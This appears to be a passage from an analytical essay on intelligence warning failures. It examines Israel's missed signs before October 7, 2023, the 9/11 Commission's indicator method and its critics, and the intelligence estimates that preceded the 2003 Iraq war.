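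In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, compared the plan with what Hamas was doing. Israeli accounts call her V. Hamas's elite Nukhba battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to practise seizing Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. Several colleagues agreed. A senior officer in the unit called the scenario "completely imaginary" and asked her to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic.

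V. was doing what the indicator method requires. She had a scenario, knew its steps, and found some of them under way. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras were reporting similar activity: mock assaults on a replica tank and observation posts, daily drone flights, and men with maps who examined the fence, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell report that a commander threatened one of these soldiers with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

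Her superiors had an argument, though a poor one. Armed groups rehearse many things they never do, and a visible exercise can be a bluff. But nobody set out which further steps would distinguish a bluff from preparation, and no one ordered analysts to look for them. When a source in Gaza told Shin Bet about a major attack and its timing, the agency set the tip aside, reasoning that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence". Zeira had made the same promise, but Israel was by then much less able to keep it, because the belief that Hamas would not invade had led it to collect less of the evidence that might have corrected that belief. Unit 8200 had cut its Gaza staff in 2021, paused collection at night and on weekends, and stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, which it considered a waste of effort. Only three people in the Gaza Division still studied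 Hamas's ground forces.

### The last night

From the evening of October 5, Hamas members gradually switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones, which would give them better reception inside Israel. At 3:03 a.m. on October 7, Shin Bet told the other security services that this and other signs could point to "Hamas offensive activity". Michigan Public (2025), reporting on Shin Bet's inquiry, puts the number of cards at 45. Officials discounted the activations because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time of year in 2022.

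Accounts of this comparison conflict. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) maintains that far more SIM cards were activated than before, and over a wider area. If so, officials disregarded the most useful part of the sign, its scale, as their predecessors had disregarded the size of the Egyptian deployment. The earlier activations may not have been harmless either. A Ynet report on the military's inquiry states that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, the same season as the SIM card activations that analysts remembered as a false alarm. Ynet's report on Jericho Wall gives different dates for the postponed attacks, so the connection is a guess. But it shows a weakness in any record of false alarms, which may include attacks that the enemy called off.

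According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an account of the IDF inquiry published in February 2025, intelligence officers received five signs, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket forces, and found an explanation for each. Most resembled earlier events that had been of no consequence. Others could be precautions, since newspapers had reported that Israel was considering assassinating Hamas leaders. Hamas had organised violent protests at the fence that summer, but Friday, October 6, was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. The quiet was reassuring, although it was consistent both with Hamas wanting calm and with Hamas concealing an invasion.

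The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, discussed the reports by phone with the head of Southern Command and others. They did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, partly because Hamas might realise from troop movements how Israel had found out. Southern Command planned to add aerial surveillance the next day.

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023. The IDF counted about 5,500 attackers, 114 breaches in the fence and 3,889 rockets fired as cover, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The attackers killed more than 1,200 people, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026), and took around 250 hostages. Of the 671 soldiers, 157 died.

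### What the inquiries found

The IDF's inquiry found a rigid mindset that night, but no negligence. It concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if any single authority had seen all the information, and that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. Center for Israel Education (2025) compared the IDF inquiry's main findings with those of the 1974 inquiry and found three in common: underestimating the enemy, missing the signs, and being unready to fight.

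A later inquiry found that the soldiers at Paga, an outpost near Gaza where 18 of them died, had never drilled for a large-scale assault (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF probe*). The commission of 1974 had made a similar criticism, that no one had prepared a defence in case warning failed.

A team under the retired general Roni Numa has examined how the military handled Jericho Wall. Its preliminary findings, which Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026) relayed from Israeli broadcasting in July, are that Israel had enough information but misinterpreted it for about a decade, under three chiefs of staff. A former inquiry officer quoted by Srugim (2026) said that the team had still not published its report by early October, ten months after its appointment. The military is conducting these inquiries into itself. A bill to create an independent state commission passed its first vote in parliament, 65 to 50, in November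 2026 (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*).

Numa's reading supports Wohlstetter's explanation, misinterpretation, over Kahn's, a lack of information. Misinterpretation seems the better explanation for the year before the attack, when Israel had the plan and knew of the drills. But a lack of information explains the last 36 hours at least as well, because Unit 8200 was not following the junior commanders who were assembling the force.

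### How new the attacks were

Neither attack was one of the harder kinds of novelty. Israel had fought full wars against Egypt and Syria in 1948 and 1967, and a war to recover lost territory was the most familiar danger it faced. The new element in 1973 was the method, a limited offensive without control of the air. Analysts might have anticipated it by asking what Egypt could gain from a war it expected to lose.

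The 2023 attack was new in its scale. Hamas had raided Israel before, mainly through tunnels, and had fired thousands of rockets. After each round of fighting, the IDF had shifted its attention to the weapon that had last surprised it, to tunnels after 2014 and to rockets after 2021. Hamas had never launched a mass overland assault from Gaza, but Israeli intelligence had its written plan for one. The plan was a good substitute for a precedent because it gave analysts the scenario, which is usually the hardest part of the method to supply. Warning still failed, so a correct scenario is not enough by itself, which matters for threats whose scenarios come from theory.

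### Betts on why failures recur

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, wrote his 1978 article with the 1973 war in mind. Inquiries after a surprise usually assume that better organisation or procedures would have prevented it. Betts argued that such improvements can reduce failures but cannot eliminate them.

Betts first argued that because reports conflict, analysts have to rely on their existing beliefs to sort them, and that those beliefs are usually right. He repeated a story about a British official who rejected every prediction of imminent war from 1903 to 1950 and said he had been wrong only twice. Analysts have no rule for when to abandon a belief that has worked well. A reform that corrected one kind of error would also encourage the opposite kind. In 1973 decision-makers trusted finished assessments too much and ignored the raw reports that contradicted them. In the Cyprus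 crisis of 1974, American officials relied on the latest raw reports and neglected the finished analysis.

Betts next argued that the major failures came mostly from leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. *Surprise Attack* (1982) extended this argument to a series of wars since 1940. The victims had usually received some warning, but lost time because they doubted it, argued about it or feared the consequences of responding. Decades later, Betts still held that failures occur "more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence" (quoted in Dujmovic's 2007 review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*).

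Each of the standard remedies, in his view, brings a new problem.

- **Worst-case analysis.** Analysts assume the most dangerous explanation of what they see. This is expensive, may alarm the other side, and produces so many false alarms that people stop responding.
- **Multiple advocacy.** Several agencies argue their cases before the leader. Bad arguments gain as much from this as good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has trouble judging between experts, or picks the view that suits him.
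- **Devil's advocates.** An official has the job of arguing against the prevailing view. Colleagues soon treat the objections as a routine and listen politely.
- **Reorganisation.** Merging agencies brings scattered evidence together but removes competing opinions, and separating them has the opposite effect. Israeli reformers after 1973 wanted several new bodies that the United States already had, and American intelligence had missed the war as well.

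Reforms also weaken over time, because an organisation that has gone many years without a surprise reassigns the staff. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet the failure still happens. Erik Dahl disputes this pessimism, arguing that sufficiently precise intelligence does prevent attacks.

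The two Israeli cases fit Betts's argument about leaders less well than his argument about remedies. In 1973 Meir and Dayan accepted a wrong estimate from the only body in the country that produced estimates, rather than dismissing a correct one. In 2023 the warnings mostly stopped at the middle ranks. Halevi, the chief of staff, could not have discounted Jericho Wall before the war because he first heard of it after the war had begun. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of operations had never been briefed on it either. Betts's thesis holds if "leaders" includes the colonels and generals of the intelligence branch, but then it is mostly a claim about hierarchy, and hierarchies can be changed.

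Even if some failures are inevitable, any particular one may have been avoidable, and the IDF itself thinks it could have disrupted the invasion. The general claim that failures are inevitable is very hard to refute, because every new surprise counts as evidence for it, while attacks that warning prevented tend to go unnoticed.

### The devil's advocate in 2023

Israel set up a devil's-advocate unit in military intelligence after the 1973 war. Betts predicted that such units would decay, and by October 2023 this one consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists.

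Its head nevertheless argued, correctly, that Hamas saw the strategic situation changing and would soon start a confrontation. He wrote this to senior political and military officials on September 21 and 26, raised it at a meeting of the intelligence branch, and presented it to the head of military intelligence on September 27, but nothing changed. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have helped, because the commanders held their view so firmly.

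One reason is that an official whose job is to contradict the majority will do so whether the majority is right or wrong, so his disagreement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Only his reasons carry information, and a busy commander has to study them to judge whether he is right. V. had no duty to dissent, which should have given her warning more weight, but she was junior to most of the officers she had to convince.

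In the weeks before the attack, Southern Command tried another form of the remedy by appointing "red teams" to challenge the assumption that Hamas was deterred. According to Ynet's report on Jericho Wall, the teams presented their findings at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically. Their next deadline was in November. An organisation that appoints its own critics may get critics who share its beliefs, and their agreement can make commanders more confident in those beliefs.

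One case can't settle whether such units are useless. Nobody has published how often the Israeli unit raised false alarms in quiet years, or how often it improved an estimate without attracting attention. Betts did not reject the idea entirely. In his later book, he suggested having a generalist known for exceptional thinking argue, in every major estimate, that the future might break with the past.

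### Acting on ambiguous warning

Copple argues against plans that wait for unambiguous warning, because nobody can guarantee a correct estimate and a government can try to depend on it less. In her view, Israel's mistake in 1973 was to make its defence depend on one particular kind of notice. Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay the call-up until Israel had less than the two days it needed, which did not require hiding a whole army. She wants planners to start from the adversary's posture and readiness, which outsiders can observe, and to begin preparing while its intentions are still uncertain.

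One argument against mobilising at every warning is that Israel's reservists are its workforce, and it can't keep them under arms whenever a neighbour holds an exercise. The alert of May 1973 cost money and weakened Elazar's authority. Another argument is that mobilisation can bring on a war. Dayan testified that he had told Elazar that calling up the reserves meant "we were going to war", and that others could use it to accuse Israel of aggression.

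A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the decision to mobilise depends on the adversary's reaction, which is as difficult to know as whether it means to attack. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of attack this week. A surprise attack would cause a loss of 100 units, an attack on a mobilised army a loss of 60, and the mobilisation itself a loss of 1. The expected loss is 10 from waiting and 7 from mobilising (1 for the call-up, plus 10 percent of 60), so mobilising is better. Now suppose that if the neighbour was not going to attack, there is a one-in-ten chance that the mobilisation frightens it into war. That adds 5.4 to the expected loss from mobilising, for a total of 12.4, and waiting is better. If mobilising would also deter half of the planned attacks, the total falls to 9.4 and mobilising is slightly better again.

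The objection is strongest against full mobilisation and much weaker against small steps. In 1973 Israel could have moved some units forward early in the week, as its northern command did, without committing itself to war. In 2023 it did not need to call up anyone. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's warning would have let him block the roads, alert the villages' security squads and have every soldier outside and equipped. Waking 671 soldiers before dawn would have taken almost no effort and was unlikely to provoke Hamas into a war. The main risk was to intelligence sources, and the commanders gave it too much weight.

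The IDF has since moved close to Copple's position. At a conference on October 4, 2026, which closed its inquiries into the attack, the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation. Fabian's *IDF chief says military learning from disaster* reports that the army will now plan for a surprise war on several fronts "even when deterrence and warnings fail", and will base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on what they seem to intend. The army wants a larger force for this, which would be a permanent expense rather than one incurred with each false alarm. The new doctrine also calls for offensive action against threats while they are still forming. The objection about provocation applies more strongly to such action, because an attack on a false alarm would start a war, while a mistaken mobilisation can be reversed by sending reservists home.

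## September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry, reported in 2004 and is best known for finding a "failure of imagination".

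Unlike Israeli officers in 2023, American officials in 2001 did not have the enemy's plan in writing. The attackers belonged to no state's army, and no one had flown a hijacked airliner into a building before. The Commission nevertheless argued that the indicator method suited the problem, because analysts who had worked out what such an attack required would have known why two reports about flight schools that summer mattered. If the Commission was right, the method can work for threats without precedent.

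### Aircraft as weapons before 2001

In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner. The hijackers probably planned to destroy it in the air above Paris, though they may have meant to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Early the next year Abdul Hakim Murad told the Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A report the next month, from an informant who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia, described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. No one could corroborate either report.

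Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism policy at the White House, had worried about attacks using aircraft since at least the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. He told the Commission that this worry came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. In 1998 he chaired a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to approve rules for using force, and no procedure existed for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

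In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described several ways bin Laden might use a hijacking, including a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged this unlikely, "an option of last resort", because they assumed he wanted to trade hostages for Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and a suicide attack would leave no hostages to trade. An intelligence briefing for President Clinton the previous December had also described a hijacking to free prisoners. Like the Israeli Concept of 1973, this theory of the enemy's aims was reasonable, but it led analysts to discount the method bin Laden eventually chose.

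The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, held exercises to practice defending against aircraft attacking from overseas. In one proposed scenario, a hijacked airliner from abroad would crash into the Pentagon. Planners dropped it because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and because they thought it "too unrealistic".

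Some experts missed the idea altogether. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1996, a commission under Vice President Al Gore canvassed specialists inside and outside government about aviation security. Its report did not mention suicide hijackings. It dealt mainly with bombs on planes, the method Yousef and Murad had planned to use to destroy airliners.

### What the Commission meant by imagination

The Commission wrote that the possibility of the attack was "imaginable, and imagined", although the phrase "failure of imagination" suggests that nobody had thought of it. Its criticism was partly that officials had not grasped the scale of the threat. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 9/11. Senior officials knew that the group was dangerous but had never settled whether it was a worse form of ordinary terrorism or something radically new. Clarke put this question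 to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in January 2001 and again a week before the attacks. His second note asked her to imagine the day after an attack, but even he put the number of Americans killed in the hundreds, not the thousands.

The intelligence agencies had produced little strategic analysis of al-Qaeda. In a national estimate of July 1995, they predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. Their 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, and they produced no further estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center created a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but the branch's chief did not start work until September 10.

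The Commission also complained that, although several people had thought of aircraft as weapons, no office had the job of testing such ideas and turning them into instructions for others. It wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

### Policy, capabilities and management

The Commission made separate findings about three other failures. On policy, it found that the government had no suitable response to al-Qaeda. The government tried individual terrorists in court and used sanctions, reprisals or war against hostile states, but al-Qaeda was a loose conspiracy with no territory of its own to threaten. Officials under both Clinton and George W. Bush regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. The Commission found no sign that anyone had offered Clinton a middle course, such as basing special forces nearby.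 Neither president retaliated for the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000.

The attack on the *Cole*, like the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, could have served as a warning shot, a smaller harmful event that reveals a larger danger early enough for people to respond. These attacks proved that al-Qaeda was hostile and competent, but they made it look like a limited problem. Clarke said one school of thought in the government treated the group as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. On that view, existing policy might have been proportionate. The Commission observed that "it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor" and that by the time everyone can see the danger, it may be too late.

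The 9/11 Commission found that agencies were still relying on capabilities from the late Cold War. NORAD watched for aircraft coming from abroad, but the hijackers took off from American airports. The FBI could not connect what its field agents knew to national priorities. Its agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an Islamist extremist taking flying lessons, in August 2001. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, heard about the case within weeks, but the FBI's acting director did not learn of it until September 11.

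The Commission's finding on management concerned how agencies shared information. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, to Kuala Lumpur and lost them in Bangkok. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. The two men landed in Los Angeles on January 15. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician. But it doubted that a watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country.

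Falkenrath (2004), a former deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, objected in a review of *The 9/11 Commission Report* that the four failures it identified do not explain how different policies could have stopped the attacks. The report comes closest to explaining this in a short passage on aircraft, where the Commission applied the indicator method to the plot.

### The four steps applied to aircraft

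The Commission summarised Cold War analysts' methods in four steps: think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify telltale indicators for the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible, and adopt defences to block the attack or at least give earlier warning.

The 9/11 Commission considered how the Counterterrorist Center could have analyzed an attack with aircraft. Analysts would have begun by looking at such an attack from the enemy's side. Suicide bombing was already a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists, who had used trucks and, against the *Cole*, a boat, so using a plane was not a large step. But hijackers cannot count on a captive pilot to fly into a building. They need a pilot of their own who can fly a large jet and is willing to die, and terrorists had never used such a person before. The Commission believed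 that analysts would soon have noticed this constraint.

A plot that needs trained pilots also needs flight training, so analysts' warning indicators could have included attempts by suspected terrorists to get lessons on large jets or buy advanced flight simulators. The government could then have required its agencies to report such cases. In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In late August, CIA officials briefed Tenet on Moussaoui's arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Since nobody had identified flight training as a warning indicator, neither the report nor the briefing affected the government's warnings.

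For the last step, officials would have examined each layer of aviation security with a suicide hijacking in mind. The Commission thought this could have led them to expand no-fly lists, search passengers the screening system flagged, put air marshals on domestic flights, strengthen cockpit doors and tell crews to expect a different kind of hijacking.

From this the Commission concluded that the methods for preventing surprise attack "did not fail" because they "were not really tried".

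### Was the method untried?

The claim accurately describes the Counterterrorist Center, with one exception. The Commission found that analysts had regularly applied such methods to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had therefore used the method on the kind of attack they considered most catastrophic, but the September 11 attacks came by other means. This shows how much the method depends on which scenarios analysts choose to work through, though it doesn't discredit the method.

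The FAA's 1999 paper is also a partial counterexample. Its analysts took the first step of imagining a suicide hijacking, but stopped when they judged it unlikely. Under the Commission's version of the method, they would have continued, because it requires indicators for the most dangerous possibilities rather than the most probable ones. An analyst who doubts that bin Laden would choose a suicide hijacking can still work out what he would need for one.

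The method was "not really tried" before the attacks, which explains why no specific warning went out, but such a warning might not have changed anything. The Israeli analyst known as V. completed most of the steps in 2023, and her superiors did not believe her. An American analyst who connected Moussaoui to a suicide hijacking in August 2001 would not have had a captured plan to point to, as V. did, and would have had to tell the FAA to prepare for a tactic that its own analysts had called a last resort.

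### Clarke's problem of volume

Clarke doubted that a warning about suicide hijackings would have stood out. He testified that it would have been one more speculative theory among many, because there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats. Wohlstetter had described the same problem of noise at Pearl Harbor.

An indicator list partly solves this problem, because analysts can use it to decide which few reports to pull from the pile. How well it works depends on how rarely the indicators appear for innocent reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts track 100 methods of attack with five indicators each, and that each indicator appears innocently twice a year. They will receive 1,000 false indications a year, or about ten per method, so three real ones would be hard to notice. If each indicator appears innocently only once in five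 years, each method gets about one false indication a year, and three in a single summer would stand out.

Thousands of people learn to fly, so flight training alone is far too common to be a useful warning sign. Flight training by people the FBI already suspected of extremism is much rarer, and the Commission described its indicator in roughly those terms. No one was counting how many such reports came in each year, because no one had adopted the indicator. The two reports of 2001 were weak evidence if an ordinary year produced dozens, but strong evidence if it usually produced none.

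### Posner on unlikely attacks

Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote on law and economics, published *Preventing Surprise Attacks* in 2005 as a critique of the Commission. He thought there were strong limits on what intelligence could prevent, and that the United States had probably reached them. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) quotes his central paradox that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and success looks improbable beforehand. The victim discounts such a danger, and weak enemies also have many more unlikely attacks open to them than strong enemies have likely ones.

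The second reason is more important, as simple arithmetic shows. If there are 100 independent methods of attack, each with a 1 percent chance of being used successfully this year, an official is right to call any one of them unlikely. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. He cannot work out from that figure which one to prepare for, and he lacks the resources to prepare for all of them.

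*U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of Posner's books in the *Alberta Law Review*, sets out the rest of his argument. Agencies have too little information, it is scattered, and any large collection of reports supports many interpretations. Analysts can easily suppose that a past event will happen again, but they struggle to adopt one that has never happened as a serious working hypothesis. Incentives inside an agency make this worse, because analysts who agree with a mistaken consensus share the blame, while a mistaken dissenter takes it alone and loses credibility with each false alarm.

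Posner therefore opposed the Commission's main remedy, a single director over all the intelligence agencies. He compared it to central planning of an economy, in which no planner can know enough, and preferred several agencies that compete and reach their own conclusions. Competing agencies alone would not have solved the problem of 2001. The FAA, NORAD, the Secret Service and Clarke had all considered the danger from aircraft, but no one drew up a list of signs to watch for.

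His paradox is strongest against lists that start from methods of attack. Many different plots require the attackers to enter the country, receive money and talk to each other. Officers following Mihdhar and Hazmi would not have needed to guess whether they planned to use a truck, a boat or a plane. For that part of the plot, the Commission's finding on management is therefore more useful than its finding on imagination.

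### Pillar on strategic success

Paul Pillar spent 28 years in American intelligence and was deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center in the 1990s. In *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, Pillar (2021) calls the agencies' work on al-Qaeda a strategic success and a tactical failure. The CIA had set up a unit on bin Laden well before most people had heard of him, and in early 2001 the annual threat assessment ranked international terrorism, and his group in particular, as the main threat to national security. But the agencies lacked information about the plot itself. Pillar thinks they will usually lack such information, because the inner planning of a small terrorist group is one of the hardest things to penetrate.

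Pillar rejects the "failure of imagination" explanation because terrorists had already tried to use airliners as weapons. He thinks the difficulty is predicting which of many imagined methods terrorists will use, and where. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the Commission had listed most of the same precedents and complained that nobody had derived warning signs from them. Pillar's argument answers that complaint only if there were too many scenarios for anyone to do so.

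Whether the strategic warning succeeded is also debatable. Grabo counts a warning as successful only when someone acts on it, and the Commission concluded that the threat "had not yet become compelling" to either president. Pillar would probably reply that this was the presidents' failure. He told Page 99 Test (2011), a blog about books, that the attack occurred despite strong strategic warning, and he called it a national myth that fixing a bureaucracy will prevent the next disaster.

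Pillar and the Commission also disagree about communication. He recalls that a senior FBI agent worked as a second deputy chief in the office next to his, and he attributes the lapses over watchlists to full in-boxes. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) still gives the more common explanation, that legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence and law enforcement from sharing information in time. The two explanations could apply to different cases. But if full in-boxes were the main cause, asking agencies to share more would make the problem worse unless they also had a better way of choosing what to read.

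### Zegart on agencies that did not change

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, blames the agencies' inability to reform. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Zegart (2007) cites the record from before the attacks to show what officials knew, in answer to the objection that everything looks obvious afterwards. The director of central intelligence told Congress every year from 1994 to 2001 that terrorism was among the top threats to national security, and in 1999 the secretary of defense predicted in *The Washington Post* that there would be an attack on American soil. Zegart also lists weaknesses in sharing information, teamwork, setting priorities and recruiting human sources. Officials knew before 2001 that the agencies needed reform, she argues, but could not get the changes made. The inquiries after the attacks found the same weaknesses.

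This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight about the general threat and the state of the agencies, but a weaker one about the plot, since a prediction of terrorism on American soil gives nobody a reason to look at flight schools. Old proposals for reform can also support the opposite conclusion. In The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design*, Pillar points out that the idea of a single intelligence director was years old, so it was not a response to anything the Commission had discovered. Congress created the post, but after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009, critics again complained that agencies had failed to connect their information, this time blaming the new director and the new National Counterterrorism Center.

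One episode suggests that attention mattered more than organizational structure. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. People were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and the arrests were widely reported. For a few weeks the agencies, including the FBI, shared information freely, even with local police and airport managers, although none of the reforms that Zegart thought necessary had happened. In the summer of 2001 Tenet and Clarke's group warned urgently that something big was coming, but their evidence was secret, there was no arrest to show on television, and FBI field offices apparently noticed nothing unusual.

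### Does the reconstruction depend on hindsight?

Some of the Commission's reconstruction does not depend on hindsight. An analyst in 1999 who thought about how planes fly could have seen that a suicide hijacking needs a willing pilot and that pilots need training. Grabo's analysts reasoned the same way about what an army needs before it can cross a border.

The choice of scenario is more doubtful, because the Commission tried its method only on the attack that took place. There were reasons to pick that scenario beforehand, since terrorists had discussed or attempted something similar several times and the 1995 estimate had named civil aviation as a target. But the same estimate named power grids and sports arenas, and the Gore commission had consulted the available experts without hearing about suicide hijackings. Among the precedents, the September 1998 report described an aircraft full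 of explosives, and Clarke's exercise used a small business jet. An analyst who started from those two might have asked collectors to watch for explosives and private planes rather than for people taking lessons in flying airliners.

The former commissioners later showed how hard it is to recognize warning signs without knowing the outcome. In *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States*, Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues (2014) looked for small events that might be signs of something larger. They asked whether a rifle attack on an electrical substation at Metcalf, California, in April 2013 was a harbinger of a concerted attack on the power grid, but they could not say. An official who read about the Arizona flight schools in July 2001 was in much the same position.

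In a fairer test, analysts would write indicator lists for many possible plots in advance, and researchers would count the hits and false alarms over several years. Without such a test, the reconstruction is good evidence that people can derive signs of an unprecedented attack from how the attack would have to work, but much weaker evidence that they would have singled out this attack among the many they could imagine.

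The Arizona report dates from July 2001 and Moussaoui's arrest from August, so even a correct reading of the flight-training evidence might have produced an alert about suicide hijackings only a few weeks before the attacks. Strengthening cockpit doors would probably have taken longer, but a notice warning crews that hijackers might want to fly the plane instead of taking hostages could have gone out in days. Neither measure depends on identifying the plotters, and stronger doors also help against ordinary hijackers. The FAA could therefore have argued for both in 1999, even though its analysts then thought a suicide hijacking unlikely.

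## Iraq's missing weapons, 2002 to 2003

On March 20, 2003, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq. The main reason its leaders gave publicly was that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. No such arsenal existed. Officials acted on a false alarm, whereas before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 1973, 2001 and 2023 they failed to act on signs of a real danger. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqis.

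### The Rumsfeld Commission

Four years before the agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq, an official inquiry had criticised them for the opposite fault, an unwillingness to go beyond their evidence. Congress had created the inquiry, chaired by former secretary of defense Donald Rumsfeld, to assess the ballistic missile threat to the United States. Its nine members disagreed about how to respond to the threat but all agreed on its size. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) concluded that North Korea or Iran could strike the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten, and that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. The CIA still thought such a threat was probably a decade away and expected to give adequate warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*.

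Intelligence analysts and the Rumsfeld Commission disagreed because the analysts measured how far a missile programme had visibly progressed, while the commissioners judged how close it might be to a first flight by looking at inputs such as foreign help, skilled staff and spending on hiding work underground. North Korea's No Dong missile showed why visible progress could mislead. Analysts had expected any country to test a missile repeatedly before deploying it, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done, but North Korea deployed the No Dong after what seems to have been one successful test. The commission found that assessments based only on what was known had lagged two to eight years behind the real programmes.

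On August 31, 1998, six weeks after the report came out, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to launch a satellite. American analysts had not expected the third stage. The launch seemed to prove the commissioners right, and at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (1998) that September, the chairman congratulated them. But the evidence for their forecast was weaker than it looked. North Korea did not successfully test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. Because the commission's five years ran from a decision that nobody could date, the delay does not refute the forecast, but it was also very hard to test.

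In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, said he thought the missile report had foreshadowed the trouble over Iraq, and accused Rumsfeld of preferring unlikely worst cases to the judgement of professionals both times. The charge is only partly fair. In a follow-up letter, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) complained that analysts would not make estimates beyond "the hard evidence they had in hand", but it also told them to work out rival hypotheses and to send collectors after facts that would disprove the favoured one. It thought that "specific evidence of absence", as opposed to a "highly ambiguous absence of evidence", could be as important as finding a weapon. In 2002 the agencies went well beyond their hard evidence on Iraq but did little to look for evidence that the weapons were absent.

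### The estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several senators asked for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons. The intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report. The agencies finished the estimate by October 1. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) stated with high confidence that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and with moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also expressed high confidence that the agencies were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs".

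The agencies started from Iraq's record. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that it had been much closer. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to 30,165. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the WMD Commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, criticises analysts for coming to presume that Iraq still had weapons, but not for suspecting it from this history. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and by the end of 2000 the agencies had still seen no firm evidence that it had restarted its nuclear work.

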